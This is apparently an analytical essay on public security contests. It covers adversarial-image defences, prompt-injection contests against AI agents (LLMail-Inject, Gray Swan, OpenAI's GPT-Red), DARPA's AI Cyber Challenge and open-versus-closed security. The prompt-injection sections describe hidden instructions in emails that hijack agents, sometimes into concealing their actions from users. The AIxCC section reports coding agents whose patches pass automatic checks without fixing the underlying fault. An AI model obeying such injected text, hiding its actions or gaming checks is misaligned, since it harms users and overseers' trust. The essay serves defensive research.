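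Entrants submitted code, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images. An attack could change each colour value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, depending on the batch. If *A* is the set of attacks that ran successfully and *N* the number of images, the score of defence *d* was

score(*d*) = (1 / |*A*|*N*) · Σₐ Σₖ [*d*(*a*(*I*ₖ)) = correct label of *I*ₖ].

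The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the score is the defence's average accuracy over all attacks and images. The organisers also calculated its lowest accuracy against any single attack, but did not use this to choose the winner.

The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks of the first kind and 65 of the second.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
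|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won all three tracks. Its defence was right 19 times out of 20 on average, but only about one time in eight against one attack. That attack hardly affected the ranking. Judging by TSAIL's raw score, 145 attacks counted. The defence averaged 95.9 per cent against the other 144, so its worst failure lowered its overall average by only about 0.6 points. A real attacker would use the successful attack every time. Worst-case scoring would have put Rafael Moraes's entry first instead of 24th.

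### What happened when attackers could see the defence

TSAIL cleaned each image before classifying it. The team trained a neural network to remove adversarial changes, and judged its success by whether the classifier's internal response to the cleaned image matched its response to the original. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained the network on 14 kinds of attack. The contest entry cleaned images separately for four classifiers and averaged their outputs.

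The team then released code and trained models. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used them to attack the method. They treated the cleaning network and the classifier as one system and repeatedly calculated which small changes would increase its error, staying within the permitted limit. They used an existing technique without modifying it. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent, and they could make the system give any label they chose. They changed each colour value by no more than 4 steps, a quarter of the contest's maximum.

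Athalye and Carlini do not mention testing the four-classifier entry itself, so their result applies to the published method. They also had access to the defence, while the contest's attackers could neither inspect nor query the defences they faced. Those attackers typically built images that fooled several well-known classifiers and hoped the images would fool unknown ones too. The TSAIL defence worked well against these attacks. Kurakin and colleagues noted that defences based on cleaning images had failed against attackers who knew about them.

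An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Surviving the attacks entered in a contest is much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving adaptive attacks. A defence's worst score in the contest is only an upper limit on its accuracy against a capable opponent, because adding another attack can lower that score but never raise it. The contest's best figure, 53.6 per cent for Moraes's entry, is also only an upper limit, and may be that high only because nobody had designed an attack for that entry.

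Athalye and Carlini defend testing against attackers who have the defender's code, even if real attackers often don't. They argue that an attacker without the exact settings may still know what kind of defence is in use, and that in their experience, methods that fail against fully informed attackers tend to fail against less informed ones too. AES entrants faced informed attackers from the start. The NIPS contest would have come closer to this if it had published the defences and then opened a second round for attacks.

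### LLMail-Inject

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending emails or editing files. It receives its user's instructions and outside material as text, and it may follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email or web page. Hiding instructions this way is called indirect prompt injection. Several organisations have run public contests to see how easily people can do it. These contests are a form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

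*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to flag it, and the assistant then sent an unauthorised message with the required contents. The organisers told participants which defences they used and how these worked, but withheld details such as the assistant's exact instructions. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, under which only a system's key needs to be secret, except that an assistant's instructions are harder to replace than a key.

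The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and received 370,724 submissions. About 180,000 emails reached the assistant without any defence flagging them, and about 3,000 of those, or 0.8 per cent of all submissions, did everything the attacker wanted. The emails that escaped detection were also less persuasive, with the assistant trying to send a message in response to 4 per cent of them, compared with 19 per cent of those the defences caught.

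However, participants could try as often as they liked, so the share of teams that eventually succeeded is more informative. On the most complex task, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60 per cent of the teams that attempted it got past a text classifier, a program that looks for suspicious wording. When a second language model judged the emails, 32 per cent succeeded, and when the organisers combined all the defences, 17 per cent did. A company could therefore block more than 99 per cent of attempts and still expect a determined attacker to get in.

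The organisers then strengthened the defences, blocked close copies of earlier attacks, and held a second phase in March and April 2025. No submission defeated GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were in place. This phase used only two of the original four tasks, and so many things changed at once that Abdelnabi and colleagues cannot tell which improvement mattered most. The attacks also seem to have improved, since the original text classifier caught 60 per cent of the phase 1 attacks that triggered the email tool but only 43 per cent of those from phase 2.

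In cryptography, designers repair a design after it is broken and others attack it again, but the NIPS contest had no such step. LLMail-Inject also limited false alarms, as its organisers adjusted each detector to flag less than 5 per cent of harmless emails in their tests. Without such a limit, a defence could win by blocking every email.

### Attacks on the latest agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, has run larger contests with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in March and April 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records. They did not know the models' names or makers. They successfully attacked every model on every type of task.

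The success rate in this contest can be calculated in two ways. Per attempt, it is 3.4 per cent, or about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. The paper gives an average of 12.7 per cent because it counts successes per user session, and a session may contain several attempts. On that measure, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to the agent.

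Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, report on a later contest in which participants attacked 13 models using only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, participants also had to get the agent to conceal from its user what it had done. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

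| | LLMail-Inject | Agent contest | Later contest on hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | December 2024 to April 2025 | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Participants | 839 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes per attempt | 0.8% in phase 1 | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Published | Platform, attacks and all but one defence | Analysis and examples | Test software and 95 attacks on a Qwen model |
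| Withheld | A Microsoft text classifier | Most of the attacks | Most of the attacks, which went to the companies and government institutes |

The success rates do not show which systems were safer, because the tasks, defences and rules differed. In the later contest, attackers saw the conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. But they had only one turn to succeed. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that when Cisco let attackers continue a conversation, their success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7 to 24.7 per cent, though single attempts worked better against a few models.

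The contests are better at comparing models under the same rules. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, reports that some models were much safer than others and that more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was less common. Dziemian and colleagues found families of attack that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Separately developed models had some of the same faults, as the students' anti-missile programs did.

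Gray Swan has repeated the contest through 2026, most recently in August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the software customers use.

Gray Swan (2026) has since drawn on its contests to build a public tracker of safety results. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in Gray Swan's latest tests of hidden instructions, compromise rates ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for an open model from Nvidia. The tests used a set of 15 attacks, so they don't show how Gemini 4 Argon would fare against people who spent weeks adapting to it. Gray Swan also sells evaluations to AI companies, but says it pays for the public ones itself and controls their conclusions.

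### Public attackers and private ones

A contest reveals only the weaknesses its participants find, and a company may find more in private. OpenAI has trained an internal model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models while they learn to resist it. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Gray Swan contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

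If these figures are right, human contestants missed most of the weaknesses. But the figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it. The public contest still supplied the scenarios and a human result for comparison. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks in training. It says that on its hardest test of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, although about 3.8 per cent of stronger attacks still succeed.

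Collecting more attacks does not always produce a better defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on the successful attacks of two automated attackers, one with 7,132 successes and the other with 4,282. On 40 difficult tasks, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection up to 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with up to 27.5 per cent for the model trained on the smaller one. The same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons. The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of the same few tricks. The experiment was small, but it suggests that contest organisers should pay for new kinds of attack as well as for the number of successes.

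### Why the method suits cryptography better

A cryptographer can state exactly how secure a design is meant to be. If the claim is that recovering a 128-bit key takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps, a published method that takes 2¹²⁰ disproves it, even though no computer could carry out that many steps. Researchers can therefore detect a weakness long before it becomes dangerous. No comparable statement exists of what a language model should do with every possible email. In most scenarios of the later Gray Swan contest, a language model had to score the agent's final answer from 0 to 10, and the organisers chose 7 as the pass mark from experience. A 3 per cent success rate also gives little indication of how close the other 97 per cent of attacks came to succeeding.

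Attackers of ciphers can also build on each other's work because there are few designs and they rarely change. Cryptographers have been studying the same AES since 2001. A language model may have a successor within months, with different weaknesses, so the assurance gained from testing the first model does not carry over to the second. In the later Gray Swan contest, successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate until the end, with no sign that participants were running out of ways to break the models.

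Finally, NIST took more than four years to turn its call for AES designs into a standard, and more than seven to produce the first post-quantum standards. Hardly anyone depended on the candidates during that time, so researchers could publish an attack in full without endangering many people. Most of the models in the Gray Swan contests were already in use, so the organisers had good reason to withhold attacks that other researchers could have learned from. AI companies could hold back a finished model while outsiders attacked it and engineers repaired the faults, as the organisers of LLMail-Inject did with their simulated assistant. But each repair that changes the model's weights produces a partly new system, which outsiders would have to attack again.

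## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds and repairs software vulnerabilities without human help. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has held two contests to develop such systems. In its Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, the teams' machines attacked and defended simplified programs on a special operating system. The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and gave the teams access to large language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, describes this as a move from laboratory demonstrations to deployable tools.

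AIxCC was unusual in testing whether systems could run unattended for days. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the winning team's repair software, explains that teams could not touch their systems after deploying them. A single failure, even one an engineer might have fixed in five minutes, could therefore stop a system from operating.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from *SoK*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Its authors had the finalists' code and the organisers' database, and they questioned every finalist team. The authors include members of three competing teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. The study's director belongs to the winning team, which helped to fund the study. These ties gave the authors better access than outsiders would have had, but also more interest in how the contest looked. They sent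 their descriptions of the systems to all seven finalists, and three confirmed them.

### From 42 teams to seven

Forty-two teams entered. Trail of Bits (2024), a security company that reached the final, says 39 competed in the semifinal, so a few may have dropped out beforehand. The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and used software that included the web server nginx and the Linux kernel. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of the seven best teams.

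The semifinal exposed two problems. Teams got credit for repairing a vulnerability only if their own system had also proved that it existed, which penalised systems that were better at repairing vulnerabilities than at finding them. Each program also needed a lot of separate engineering before the systems could work on it. For the final, the organisers dropped the proof requirement and switched to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service with ready-made test set-ups for more than 1,000 open-source projects. They also held three unscored practice rounds so that they and the teams could find problems early.

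The scored final ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in C and Java programs, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines of code. They wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not reproduce memorised answers. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a system had to search a whole program. In the other 32, it had to check a recent change, much as a reviewer would before accepting new code.

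According to DARPA, the prizes in the final were $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third, which brought the competition's total prize money to more than $29 million. All seven finalists had to release their systems as open source afterward.

### Points for saving a maintainer's time

The organisers scored each submission on how much work it would save the software's maintainers, or how much it would waste if it was wrong.

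| Submission | Points | What the system had to provide |
|---|---:|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A repair that removes the vulnerability and keeps the program working |
| Report assessment | 0.5 to 1 | A judgement on whether a warning from a code-analysis tool is correct |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | A grouping of the proof, patch and warning that concern the same vulnerability |

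Proofs, patches and assessments earned full points at the start of a task and half at the deadline. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole program and six hours to check a change. If the value fell steadily, a patch submitted three hours into a six-hour task would have earned 4.5 points instead of 6. Bundles kept their full value, and teams could revise them until the deadline.

The organisers also multiplied each team's score on a task by a factor that depended on its accuracy. The examples in *SoK* fit the formula

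factor = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of the team's submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost nothing. At 50 per cent it lost 6 per cent of its points, and at 40 per cent it lost 13.

These penalties were mild enough to encourage more guessing than most maintainers would welcome. Suppose a system has made four correct submissions worth 20 points in total and can add four guesses, of which one will probably be right and earn 5 points. With five correct submissions out of eight, its score would be 25 × (1 − (3/8)⁴), or about 24.5. The guesses would raise its score by 4.5 points, but a maintainer would have to read and reject three bad submissions to get one more good one.

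### Seven systems

The finalists disagreed about how much to rely on language models. They also disagreed about how much risk to take, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) noted before the results. The table shows what each team spent on computing and models during the final. The numbers of correct patches are calculated from the accuracy rates in *SoK*.

| System and team | Approach | Score | Spending | Correct patches |
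|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atlantis, Team Atlanta | Several independent bug-finders that share useful inputs, and eight repair agents | 392.8 | $103,300 | 31 of 37 |
| Buttercup, Trail of Bits | Fixed sequences of small steps, with mid-priced language models where ordinary tools fall short | 219.4 | $39,600 | 19 of 24 |
| RoboDuck, Theori | Language-model agents that direct the whole process, starting from suspected bugs | 210.7 | $31,800 | 20 of 63 |
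| FuzzingBrain, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate language-model strategies in a simple framework | 153.7 | $75,400 | 14 of 60 |
| Artiphishell, Shellphish | 53 components covering the widest range of techniques | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 of 11 |
| BugBuster, 42-b3yond-6ug | Conventional testing and program analysis, with language models in minor roles | 105.0 | $39,800 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | A central program that distributes tasks among several language models and testing tools | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 of 3 |

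Having several teams clearly helped. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. Atlantis submitted 43 correct proofs, some of which may have been for real vulnerabilities, so other teams must have found at least 11 planted ones that it missed. One expects this gain from parallel search, although some of it arose because Atlantis malfunctioned on certain tasks, not because its rivals had better ideas.

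The teams also duplicated much of one another's work. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the published code and found that each team had built its own tools for tracking spending on language models, choosing between models, rebuilding programs and testing patches.

The accuracy penalty was mild, but it cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money. Two thirds of Theori's patches were wrong, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few tasks, and it lost 16.3 points. Without the penalty, it would have finished second with about 227 points.

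FuzzingBrain came fourth although its team was one of the smallest. An AI system wrote more than 90 per cent of FuzzingBrain's code. A team that small could hardly have built a competitive system two years earlier, which suggests that the number of capable entrants in such contests may grow quickly.

### Why reliability decided the ranking

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80 per cent more than Trail of Bits, mainly because its system, Atlantis, kept working throughout the final. The final had seven phases, each with new tasks. Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck were competitive at first, but Buttercup's score stopped rising after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth.

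The teams did not send the organisers all their logs, so nobody knows for certain what happened. The most likely cause is a task in the third phase that involved Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Its compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, and a system that did not manage its disks carefully could run out. Another problem was that RoboDuck was still working on a task from the first phase during the third phase.

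Other systems failed in equally mundane ways. The computer that scheduled Lacrosse's work ran out of memory after the system had produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability. BugBuster earned more points for proofs than any system except Atlantis, but it lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in how it submitted patches, and it finished sixth. Shellphish set one of Artiphishell's spending limits incorrectly. Even Atlantis silently failed on every task involving POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files. Team Atlanta wrote afterwards that the contest had required "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new ideas.

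Reliability mattered even more because many of the vulnerabilities were fairly easy to find. Engineers have long searched for such bugs by fuzzing, which requires no language model. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and checks for crashes. Modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further. In parallel fuzzing, many copies of the fuzzer run at once and share useful inputs.

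*SoK* tested ordinary parallel fuzzing on the contest programs, and it found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities. It found 30 of 40 in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often have to follow complicated formats that random changes usually break.

This was an easier test than the contest. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to one part of the software, and some of the contest programs had dozens of them. The researchers ran their fuzzer only on harnesses that could reach a planted vulnerability. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and counted a vulnerability as found if any of three runs found it. A contest system had to divide its resources among all the harnesses without knowing which could reach a vulnerability.

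The organisers made most of the Wireshark vulnerabilities easy to find because they wanted to test whether systems could repair them and tell them apart. But the Wireshark tasks began only in the third phase, so only systems still running by then could benefit. According to the study, a system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and a basic repair agent could have finished in the top three. That is plausible given how many points the stronger teams missed, but nobody entered such a system.

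### What the language models added

The finalists found 22 planted vulnerabilities that parallel fuzzing had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. *SoK* attributes most of this gain to language models, because three of the teams had added little besides these models to basic fuzzing and still found several of the vulnerabilities. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code, which indicated roughly where to look. Two teams had also built directed fuzzers, conventional tools that concentrate on a chosen part of a program, but these found no vulnerability in a recent change that the other teams had missed.

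The models were particularly useful when an input had to satisfy conditions that random changes rarely meet. For example, a program may decompress a file or decode special characters before it reaches the vulnerable code. A model can read the code, work out what the file must contain, and write a short script that produces it. The models did worse when the input had to pass through several cryptographic steps, because small errors accumulated.

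Since the teams found 54 planted vulnerabilities, they must have found 32 of the 34 that ordinary fuzzing could reach. Seven more went undetected by both the teams and the fuzzer. Several of these were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where one easily triggered delay kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach deeper faults. No team's system temporarily fixed this delay so that fuzzing could continue.

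Individual teams missed many more easy vulnerabilities, often because they made a wrong assumption about testing. For example, one fault in systemd, which manages services on Linux, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but systems that ran it only once discarded a valid proof.

### Patches that passed every automatic check

A patch can stop a crash without repairing the fault. *SoK* measured how often this happens by giving two AI agents a working proof of each planted vulnerability and asking them to repair it. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple repair agent from Atlantis. Automated checks tested whether each patched program compiled, no longer crashed on the proof, and passed its functional tests. Two experts then read every patch that passed these checks.

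They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches, or 37.7 per cent, and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57, or 45.6 per cent.

Some patches stopped a failure without fixing its cause. For example, an agent might cut off an infinite loop after a fixed number of iterations. Other patches changed what the program did. One stopped a crash in an image library but gave pixels at the edges of images the wrong colour, and another rewrote links in an archive when it should only have checked that they were safe. A third stopped a crash but introduced a memory leak. The functional tests did not cover any of these cases.

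The contest systems seem to have done better. About 16 per cent of the patches from Atlantis and 21 per cent of those from Buttercup were incorrect. These rates come from the contest's own scoring, which tested each patch against the proofs submitted by all the teams. This method catches a patch that fixes only one route to a crash, but it can miss one that changes the program's behaviour in other ways, so the true share of incorrect patches may be higher.

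Artiphishell submitted no incorrect patches, possibly because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch and discarded any doubtful ones. Its 11 patches earned about half as many points as Buttercup's 24. A maintainer with little time might still prefer Artiphishell, so the contest's ranking is a poor guide for someone who values accuracy above coverage.

Counting each vulnerability once, the teams together found 54 of the 63 and patched 43. They therefore patched 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities they found and 68 per cent of the total. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) mistakenly gives 68 per cent as the share of identified vulnerabilities that the teams patched.

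### Real vulnerabilities and their cost

The systems also found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 when it announced the results in August 2025, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six C vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, the systems repaired 11 of the 18, all in Java programs.

*SoK* gives a higher total of 25, with ten in C programs and 15 in Java programs. The systems repaired 12 of them. DARPA published its count on the day of the awards, whereas the researchers had months to go through the organisers' records, so they may have identified more. The total also depends on when two crashes count as the same fault. Nine of the 25 are in PDFBox, and several of those are stack overflows, which can occur in many places for a single reason, so analysts might differ on whether to count them separately.

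Either number is good for six days of unattended work on programs that volunteers and companies had already tested for years. But the longer list is mostly crashes and exhausted memory, so the total is a poor measure of how much damage an attacker could have done.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task, but did not explain what it counted as a task. It compared this figure with bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to *SoK*, the seven teams spent about $355,000 on computing and models during the final and submitted 99 correct patches. Each correct patch therefore cost around $3,600 on average, including the search for the vulnerability and all failed attempts. That could still be cheaper than hiring an expert, but it excludes the cost of the two years the teams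 spent building their systems.

### What happened to the code

Four teams released their systems on the day of the awards, and the other three promised to follow within weeks. DARPA and ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-sponsored the contest, offered another $1.4 million to teams that got their technology into software used in critical infrastructure. The three winning teams told CyberScoop that they would put most of their prize money into further research or look for ways to sell their systems.

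More than half a year later, Chin and colleagues found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had written all seven for the contest's cloud set-up, which the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. The components were also hard to separate, so combining the bug-finder from Atlantis with the repair software from Buttercup would have meant rewriting one of them. A system without spending controls could also cost more than $1,000 an hour to run.

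"Largely unusable" is a little strong, since the same paper records that Trail of Bits, Theori and the FuzzingBrain team had released versions that run on a single computer, and that Shellphish had published instructions for doing so. But even with these versions, it was hard to combine parts from different teams' systems or run the systems under the same conditions.

Chin and colleagues therefore built OSS-CRS, a free framework that runs different systems on an ordinary machine, limits what each may spend, and lets them share their findings. Adapting the three main bug-finding parts of Atlantis took between one and just over four days of work each. They left out concolic execution, a complicated technique that calculates the inputs needed to reach a particular piece of code, because it caused compatibility problems. It had contributed only 1.7 per cent of Atlantis's results in the contest.

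They then ran the adapted system on eight open-source projects. Each run lasted up to 24 hours on half of a 32-core machine, with at most $50 for language models. During the contest, Atlantis had spent about $600 on models per scored task. The cheaper version found ten new bugs, three of them serious. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one more, and not yet responded to the other six.

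This is the best evidence that the contest produced something useful outside the competition. However, the people who adapted Atlantis work at the university where much of it was developed, and several had competed with it. They knew the system far better than a maintainer who downloads the code would. They also read every patch before sending it to the maintainers, so their results don't show that the system can be trusted to make repairs alone.

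The tightest limit may be the time maintainers have to review the results. Chin and colleagues describe how curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of FFmpeg, a video library, criticised Google for reporting valid bugs without offering patches. A system that supplies a proof and a patch with each report addresses some of these complaints, but if a third of its patches are subtly wrong, someone still has to study each one.

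### What closed developers found

Several companies have used private systems to search the same kinds of open-source software. In August 2025, the month of the AIxCC awards, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source programs such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick. In October, Google DeepMind reported that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source code. *SoK* mentions the "striking performance" of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model.

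These totals are larger than the contest's 18 or 25, but they do not show that closed development works better. The companies chose their own targets, worked for as long as they liked, and did not publish their total costs or how many attempts failed. Human experts checked Big Sleep's reports and CodeMender's patches before the companies sent them out, whereas the contest forbade human help, as Trail of Bits (2025) emphasised. Anthropic also had a newer model than any available to contest entrants in the summer of 2025.

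The open competition also depended on closed commercial models. AIxCC teams spent about 94 per cent of their language-model budgets on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AIxCC's results presentation, the three models that each leading team used most were all closed, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Two teams had trained open models for the contest, but only one used them in the final. *SoK* explains that the rules gave teams little reason to do more, because adapting an open model was expensive and uncertain while a commercial one was ready to use.

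The contest mainly produced open software for directing closed models. Anyone can study that software, but most people who run it will have to buy access from the companies that provide those models. If a company raises its prices or withdraws a model, a published system could become more expensive or less capable. However, OSS-CRS lets users replace one model with another, including one that runs on their own computers, so the published tools may improve whenever someone releases a better model.

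### The missing control group

AIxCC did not include a closed team with the same money, time and tasks, so we don't know whether the $29 million in prizes achieved more than the same amount would have inside one company. The organisers also didn't enter a simple system of their own, which would have shown directly how much the teams' two years of work added to ordinary fuzzing and a standard coding agent. *SoK* could only estimate this afterwards in a laboratory.

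DARPA reports that the teams found 37 per cent of the planted vulnerabilities in the semifinal and 86 per cent in the final, while the share they patched rose from 25 to 68 per cent. Between the two rounds, AI companies released much better models, and the organisers changed the programs, increased the budgets and stopped requiring a team to prove a vulnerability before it could earn points for a patch. Competition may have driven much of the improvement, but nobody can separate its effect from these other changes.

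The contest is even weaker evidence about sharing code. The finalists published their systems only after the final, so the release could not have improved anyone's score. It is also unclear which parts of the winning system others should copy. *SoK* did not remove techniques one at a time to measure their effects, and Chin and colleagues have not yet measured whether systems from different teams work better together.

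Some of these gaps could still be filled, because the code and most of the tasks are available. Chin and colleagues are developing a benchmark that runs different systems with the same computing power and spending limits. A company could run its private system on the same programs without publishing its code. The comparison would need new vulnerabilities, because the latest models may have been trained on the ones planted in 2025.

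## Whether published code and weights are safer than closed ones

The AIxCC finalists published programs that find vulnerabilities, and criminals can run them as easily as maintainers can. The fourth premise in the case for open competition is that publication still helps people who repair a system more than people who attack it. Programmers have argued about this for decades. Some of their answers also apply to AI model weights, but others depend on features of ordinary code that weights lack.

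### Many eyes

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for open code in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He was explaining how volunteers had built Linux. He meant that if enough people test a program and read its code, someone will soon notice each fault and someone else will find the fix obvious.

But attackers can read the code too, and nothing in the slogan implies that they will learn less from it than the volunteers do.

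### Anderson's model

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He based this on a standard model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it.

Suppose that each test has a small probability ε of triggering a particular bug, and that testers remove every bug they find. After *t* tests, the probability that this bug remains is about *e*^(−ε*t*). Testers find the common bugs first, so a well-tested program contains mostly rare ones. Anderson takes the number of bugs with a rate near ε to be proportional to *k*/ε, where *k* is smaller for better code. Adding up all the bugs gives the chance that the next test will find one:

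∫ ε · (*k*/ε) · *e*^(−ε*t*) dε = *k*/*t*.

A program therefore has to undergo ten times as much testing to become ten times as hard to break.

Now suppose that the owner hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Each rate ε falls to ε/λ for testers and attackers alike, and the sum becomes

∫ (ε/λ) · (*k*/ε) · *e*^(−ε*t*/λ) dε = *k*/*t*.

The λs cancel. The testers have removed fewer bugs, but attackers have correspondingly more trouble finding the ones that remain.

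A company can gain an advantage by letting its own staff test with the source code while everyone else works without it, but Anderson thought this advantage would usually be small because outsiders do so much more testing. If the staff run *t*ₛ tests and outsiders run *t*ₒ, the model gives an attacker's success rate of *k*/(λ*t*ₛ + *t*ₒ) for the closed program and *k*/(*t*ₛ + *t*ₒ) for an open one. With 30 employees and 30,000 outside testers, each working for a year, secrecy lowers the attacker's success rate by only about 9 per cent even if λ is 100. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the paper, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. At λ = 4, an open program would overtake the closed one if openness attracted more than 90 extra person-years of testing.

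AI may change this balance. If a company can run a bug-finding system on its private code for the equivalent of 30,000 person-years, it would do as much testing as outsiders do. If bugs are also four times harder to find without the source code (λ = 4), the closed program would be 2.5 times harder to attack than an open one with the same testing. But the same systems can search open code, as Google and Anthropic have done, so outside testing is increasing too.

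Anderson's result that open and closed software are equally secure assumes many independent bugs, which people find at random and fix immediately. He did not claim that the result holds in practice, but wanted to draw attention to how real systems differ from these assumptions. Testers may ignore dull parts of a program. Vendors may keep quiet about a flaw until somebody embarrasses them, and customers may not install the fix. Hostile testers are often better at finding faults than testers the vendor pays.

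Attackers also have an advantage that doesn't depend on openness. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs to find only one of them, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1 per cent of the total, and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker finds.

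### Heartbleed and xz

Two failures of open-source software show how far practice can depart from the model. OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. From March 2012, it contained a flaw now known as Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a short message with a stated length of up to 64 kilobytes and receive that much of the server's memory in reply, which could include passwords or private keys.

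The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL's public code for two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company, Codenomicon, independently found it in 2014. Millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but it had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Anderson had warned that a component's security depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, and that volunteers mostly fix failures that irritate them, which Heartbleed did not do because the software appeared to work.

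OpenSSL's developers released a fix on the day they announced the Heartbleed flaw, but some users were slow to install it. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable two days later. Attacks had begun within a day of the announcement.

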